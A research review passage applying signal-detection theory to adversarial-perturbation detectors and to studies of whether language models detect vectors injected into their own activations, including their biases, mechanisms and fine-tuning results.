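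For detectors without such guarantees, the detection rate usually changes with ε. *ReLATE+* (2025), which looks for tampering in time series such as sensor readings, reported poor detection at an ε of 0.01, much better detection at 0.1 and close to 100% for several attacks at 0.2. The batch test of Zhou and colleagues was nearly perfect with 50 images at an ε of 4/255 and above. Both results fit the ideal-observer calculation, where d′ for an unknown perturbation is proportional to the square of its size.

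Detectability also depends on the type of perturbation. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations* (2026) compared attacks on an object-detection network with disturbances that were not designed to fool it, at strengths from 0.25 to 16. Detection of the attacks improved as they grew stronger. Up to a strength of 4, detection of the other disturbances stayed close to chance, and they did not harm the network's performance. The detector works from the network's output, so it probably misses changes that barely affect the output. Missing such changes is reasonable for security, but a detection threshold given only as a value of ε is incomplete because it omits the type of perturbation.

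Definitions of robustness differ on whether a detector should reject very small perturbations. Tramèr's definition counts rejecting a tampered image as a success however slight the tampering, even if the classifier would have labelled the image correctly. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) instead penalises rejection most for the smallest perturbations, so that a good system labels slightly altered images and reserves rejection for heavily altered ones. On CIFAR-10, its method reduced the total penalty for errors and rejections by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods, under attacks adapted to each defence.

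## Whether language models can detect changes to their own activations

An experimenter can change a network's activations partway through the computation while leaving the input unchanged, unlike an adversarial perturbation, which changes the input. The usual method is activation injection, which adds a chosen vector to a language model's residual stream while the model runs. The experimenter then asks the model whether anything has changed. The text is the same with and without the injection, so the model cannot get the answer from it.

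### Injected concepts in Claude models

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested nine of Anthropic's Claude models. To make a vector for a concept such as dust, Lindsey recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for the same request with other words in place of "dust". In the main experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its network, then asked whether it detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added a concept vector to the activations at one layer, from just before the question through the answer.

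An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded most often, on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer. That layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. With a 20% hit rate, that implies a sensitivity (d′) of at least about 1 and a strict criterion for answering "yes". An unbiased observer with a d′ of 1 would answer about 69% of such questions correctly, so the low hit rate is partly due to the strict criterion. The requirement to name the concept lowers it further.

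Opus 4.1 was best at detecting injected concept vectors at strengths 2 and 4. It usually failed to report weak injections, and strong ones made it ramble about the concept or produce garbled text, so success did not rise steadily with strength as it would on an ordinary psychometric function. Detection also depended on the vector's direction. A random vector had to be as long as a concept vector at strength 8 before Opus 4.1 detected it, and then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

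### Injections that make "yes" likelier

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that an injection can make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. They injected concept vectors into Llama-3.1-8B while it read a sentence, then asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought. They measured how much higher the model scored "YES" than "NO" as the next word, and counted any rise in this difference above its usual level as a detection. By this standard, accuracy reached 97.3% for strong injections at the first layer.

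They then repeated the injections but asked unrelated questions, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. The preference for "YES" rose by 3.22 on these questions and by 3.19 on the question about injected thoughts. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two rises had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average. Llama's apparent detection was therefore a general shift toward answering "YES".

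Counting false alarms on unaltered trials does not reveal this problem, because the criterion shifts only during an injection. Without an injection, Llama's score for "YES" was 3.96 below its score for "NO", which gives a 2% chance of answering "YES" if those are the only two options. A rise of 3.19 increases that chance to about 32%. An experimenter who saw 32% hits and 2% false alarms would calculate a d′ of 1.6, even though the model had detected nothing.

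Lindsey had also asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions during injections and found no increase in "yes" answers. This is good evidence that the Claude result is not just due to the same bias. However, counting answers can miss a shift that comparing scores would reveal. If "yes" starts 10 points behind "no" on an obvious factual question, a rise of 3.2 points leaves its probability at only about 0.1%.

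Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, provide further evidence against a simple push towards "yes". Working mainly with Gemma3-27B, they took pairs of concepts that the model often detected, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the difference and its opposite. Both triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs, which could not happen if detection depended on a single direction that favours "yes". This does not rule out a more general effect in which any large disturbance weakens a default "no", so control questions are still necessary.

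Macar and colleagues also found that Gemma without post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, reported injections on about 40% of trials with one and 42.3% of trials without one, so its d′ was about zero. The post-trained version detected 10.8% of injections at strength 2 and gave no false alarms. When they removed the direction in its activations that makes it refuse requests, its detection rate rose to 63.8% and its false alarm rate to 7.3%.

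They describe this increase as a sign of hidden ability, but it may be mostly a change in the model's criterion for answering "yes". The altered model has a d′ of 1.8. If the original model's true false-alarm rate was 0.1%, its d′ was also about 1.8, so removing the direction made it more likely to answer "yes" without making it more sensitive.

### Locating and comparing injections

A forced-choice test avoids the bias towards answering "yes". Hahami and colleagues showed Llama ten numbered sentences, injected a concept vector over the words of one, and took the number with the highest score as the model's answer. At the best combination of layer and injection strength, accuracy was 88%, compared with 10% for guessing. This corresponds to a d′ of roughly 2.9.

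In another test, they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked Llama which injection was stronger. They ran each pair twice with the strengths swapped, so that a preference for the first or second sentence would cancel out. The best accuracy was 83%, or a d′ of about 1.3. Llama could therefore use information about the injections that did not show in its yes/no answers.

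These injections were large. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) measured the typical length of the model's activation vectors at the layer where Hahami and colleagues got 88%. The injected vector was about twice that length. The 88% result shows that Llama can locate a large disturbance, but it doesn't show how small a disturbance Llama could locate.

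### Ratio or difference between strengths

Strengths of 2 and 6 differ by the same amount as strengths of 3 and 7, but their ratio is larger (3 compared with 2.3). An observer that compares strengths by ratio should tell 2 and 6 apart more easily, while one that compares them by difference should do equally well on both pairs. At layer 3, Llama scored 73% on 2 and 6 but 83% on 3 and 7.

This is evidence against Weber's law for injection strength, although two pairs at one layer are not a systematic test. The result does not fit a pure difference rule either. An internal response that grows faster than injection strength could explain this pattern. For example, if the response grew with the square of the strength, the responses to the two injections would differ by 40 units in the first pair and 32 in the second.

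*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) used three pairs of strengths with a ratio of 5: 1 and 5, 2 and 10, and 10 and 50. Weber's law predicts the same accuracy for all three. Separate results for each pair would allow a better test of the law, but the paper gives only averages across them.

Normalisation is a reason to expect the law to fail at the highest strengths. Suppose an injected vector is at right angles to an activation vector of length 2.46, the typical length that Rubin and colleagues measured. After the model rescales the sum to length 1, the injected component is 0.38 at strength 1, 0.90 at strength 5, 0.97 at strength 10 and 1.00 at strength 50. With fixed noise, strengths 10 and 50 would be much harder to tell apart than strengths 1 and 5, even though both pairs differ by a factor of five.

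### How an injection reaches the answer

In both forced-choice tests, Llama's accuracy fell to chance when Hahami and colleagues made the injection at a later layer. In the strength comparison, accuracy averaged 47% for injections at layers 15 to 30. The researchers propose that later injections leave too few layers for the model to turn the disturbance into an answer.

They traced this process in a version with five sentences, where random guessing is right 20% of the time. After an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) in the next layer shifted their attention most strongly towards the altered sentence. The correct answer took longer to form. When the researchers converted each layer's activations directly into word scores, they got the right sentence 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20.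 Meanwhile, the disturbance faded as the model processed it.

These experiments set injection strength as an absolute length. Activation vectors usually get longer with depth because every layer adds to them, so an injection of strength 5 is a smaller relative change at a later layer. This cannot fully explain the drop in accuracy at later layers, because when Rubin and colleagues scaled their injections to the typical activation at each layer of OLMo 3 32B, an open model, accuracy still fell from 89.6% at layer 0 to 37.7% at layer 6.

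The advantage of early layers seems to conflict with Lindsey's best results, which came from injections two-thirds of the way through the model. The two studies injected vectors at different positions in the text, which could explain the conflict. Lindsey injected them throughout the question and answer, so the disturbance was already present where the model wrote its reply. Hahami and colleagues injected them only at the words of a sentence, so the model had to carry the information from there to the end of the prompt.

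In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that different attention heads influence whether a model reports a change and which location it names. They gave three models ten labelled words and let them answer with a label or "none". Replacing the outputs of 32 "gate heads" with outputs from an unaltered run suppressed reports of a change, even when other heads still carried its location. One or two later "router heads" had the most influence on which location the model named. When the gate heads and router heads received information from injections at different positions, the models named the router heads' position on 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position on 3% to 5%.

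Macar and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Gemma3-27B, but mainly in the layers that process each token separately. Some features there support a default answer of "no", and many earlier features suppress them when an injection is present. Undoing that suppression for the features that most strongly favoured "no" cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. These features behave somewhat like a criterion, since the evidence must be strong enough to suppress them before the model reports a change.

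Whether a model detects a change to its activations depends on the change's direction as well as its size. At one strength, Gemma detected the vector for trees 97% of the time and the vector for monuments 0% of the time. Zou and colleagues found that vectors the models located more accurately caused only slightly larger changes in the gate heads' inputs, but those changes lined up better with what the heads respond to. A single threshold for all directions would therefore be misleading, as it would be for images.

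### What successful detection shows

Researchers have disputed since 2025 whether success in these tests shows that models monitor their own states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that every injection also puts the model in an unusual state, so a model could pass by detecting anything unusual. To separate the two explanations, they added a "gaslight" condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, without injecting anything.

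When the only options were an injected thought and no intervention, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injection in this condition too. Neither option described what had happened, so these answers are hard to interpret. A second test is more informative because it added an option for text manipulation. Llama scored near chance and chose "injection" disproportionately often, while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports fit a general sensitivity to irregularity.

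This is good evidence that these models cannot identify the source of a disturbance, but they may still detect one, just as a person can hear ringing without knowing whether it comes from the room or from their own ears. Singh and colleagues accept that identifying the source is a separate ability. Their stricter requirement for introspection is that the model represents facts about its own representations. They note that a program could detect injections without meeting this requirement, just by checking whether its activations exceed a certain size. Such a program would still have a difference threshold, so researchers can measure thresholds without settling what counts as introspection.

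Zou and colleagues argue that the models do not rely on a general anomaly detector. When they replaced one of the ten words instead of injecting a vector, models named the new word's position only 0.87% to 11.13% of the time. But a new word is unlikely to register as an anomaly in a list of separate words. The gaslight prompt is a much stronger test of whether text can produce the same reports.

Their other argument is that random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors did not make models report changes more often than usual. The comparison favours the concept vectors, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located most accurately in earlier trials but did not select the random vectors. The "none" option could also have hidden some sensitivity. The table shows how often the models named a position when the labels were digits in order. The last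 column is calculated from the two before it, and guessing would give 10%.

| Model | Concept vector: correct position | Random vector: any position | Random vector: correct position | Share of named positions that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 3.4% | 0.8% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 24.9% | 6.7% | 27% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 4.6% | 0.0% | 0% |

Qwen and Llama rarely named a position after a random injection, but when they did, they were right more than twice as often as guessing would predict. They may therefore have been sensitive to random vectors, but usually too weakly to report them. A few prompts may account for these answers, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

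Rubin and colleagues found clearer sensitivity to random vectors when the model had to pick a sentence and could not answer "none". With injections at layer 6, the OLMo model identified which of nine sentences had been altered 32.6% of the time for random vectors and 42.8% of the time for concept vectors, compared with 11.1% for guessing. The two studies used different models and layers, so the missing "none" option may not explain the whole difference.

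For their main finding, they trained a linear classifier to test how easily the altered sentence can be identified from OLMo's activations at the end of the prompt. The injected vectors were added at layer 0 and were four times as long as a typical activation. The table compares the classifier's answers with the model's own.

| Stage of training | Linear classifier | Model's own answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
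| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The classifier scored 37.2% even before training. The architecture therefore carries traces of an injection to later tokens, and much of what the model learns is how to use those traces in an answer. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model that can locate an injection does not necessarily have broader access to its own computation. Explaining why it reached a decision, for example, might require information that is much harder to recover.

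The released model located injections well without any post-training as an assistant. But Macar and colleagues found that a base model from the same family could not tell injected trials from unaltered ones when asked a yes/no question. That ability appeared only after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The two studies used different injections, but one plausible explanation is that post-training improves how models answer the yes/no question more than it improves their sensitivity to injections.

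### Training models to detect injections

Training on the task can greatly improve detection. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2026), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models on vectors for 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, improved from 7.9% to 95.5% detection and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. No model gave a false alarm on unaltered inputs. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, reached 43.3%.

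They also varied the injection strength, which gives something close to a psychometric function. Their Gemma 2 9B detected 0% of injections at strength 0.5, 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2. At strength 1, the injected vector equals the difference between the activations for a request about the concept and the average for requests about ordinary objects. The model's detection threshold was therefore about as large as the change a new topic would cause.

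Fonseca Rivera and Africa consider this sharp rise consistent with a formula in which d′ is proportional to strength, but it is too sharp for the simplest version. If the criterion is fixed, the results at strengths 1 and 2 imply 29% detection at strength 0.5 and 11% false alarms, but both observed rates were zero. A process that cancels small disturbances, as in the stable regions of the residual stream, could produce a sharper rise.

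How well detection transferred to other kinds of vectors depended on the vectors' direction. The researchers built concept vectors by several methods and gave them all the same length. Gemma detected 64% to 96% of those whose cosine similarity to the type used in training was about 0.7 or higher (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). It detected 1% to 9% of those with a similarity below 0.3. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that the model learned to recognise a family of directions rather than anomalies in general.

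The model also ignored random vectors, but this is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because an eighth of the training examples taught it to answer "no" to random noise. Its behaviour therefore cannot show how a model without this training would treat noise.

Macar and colleagues trained a single vector, which they added to Gemma3-27B at every token. On 100 concepts not used in training, the vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms. A looser criterion would normally raise false alarms too, so this is better evidence of improved sensitivity than the effect of removing the refusal direction.

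Training on forced choices has produced less transfer between tasks. Hahami, Sinha and Jain trained Llama models to locate an altered sentence among ten, then tested them on new concepts across many layers and strengths. The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 60.6%, but the 8-billion-parameter model's rose only from 16.8% to 28.3%. Training the smaller model on random noise rather than concept vectors raised its accuracy on concept vectors to only 14.9%.

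They also report that the smaller model's accuracy at comparing injection strengths rose from 30.2% to 52.2% without training on that task. Since guessing gives 50%, the trained model was barely better than chance on average. The untrained model's 30.2% suggests it tended to choose the weaker injection, so training may have removed this tendency without teaching the model to compare strengths.

Detecting an injection did not help models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected vectors that pushed five models towards wrong answers to factual questions. The versions trained to detect injections gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the original versions. Part of the reason is that strong injections often made the original models incoherent, while the trained models still gave fluent wrong answers. The training also damaged other abilities. Gemma 2 9B's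 score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%.
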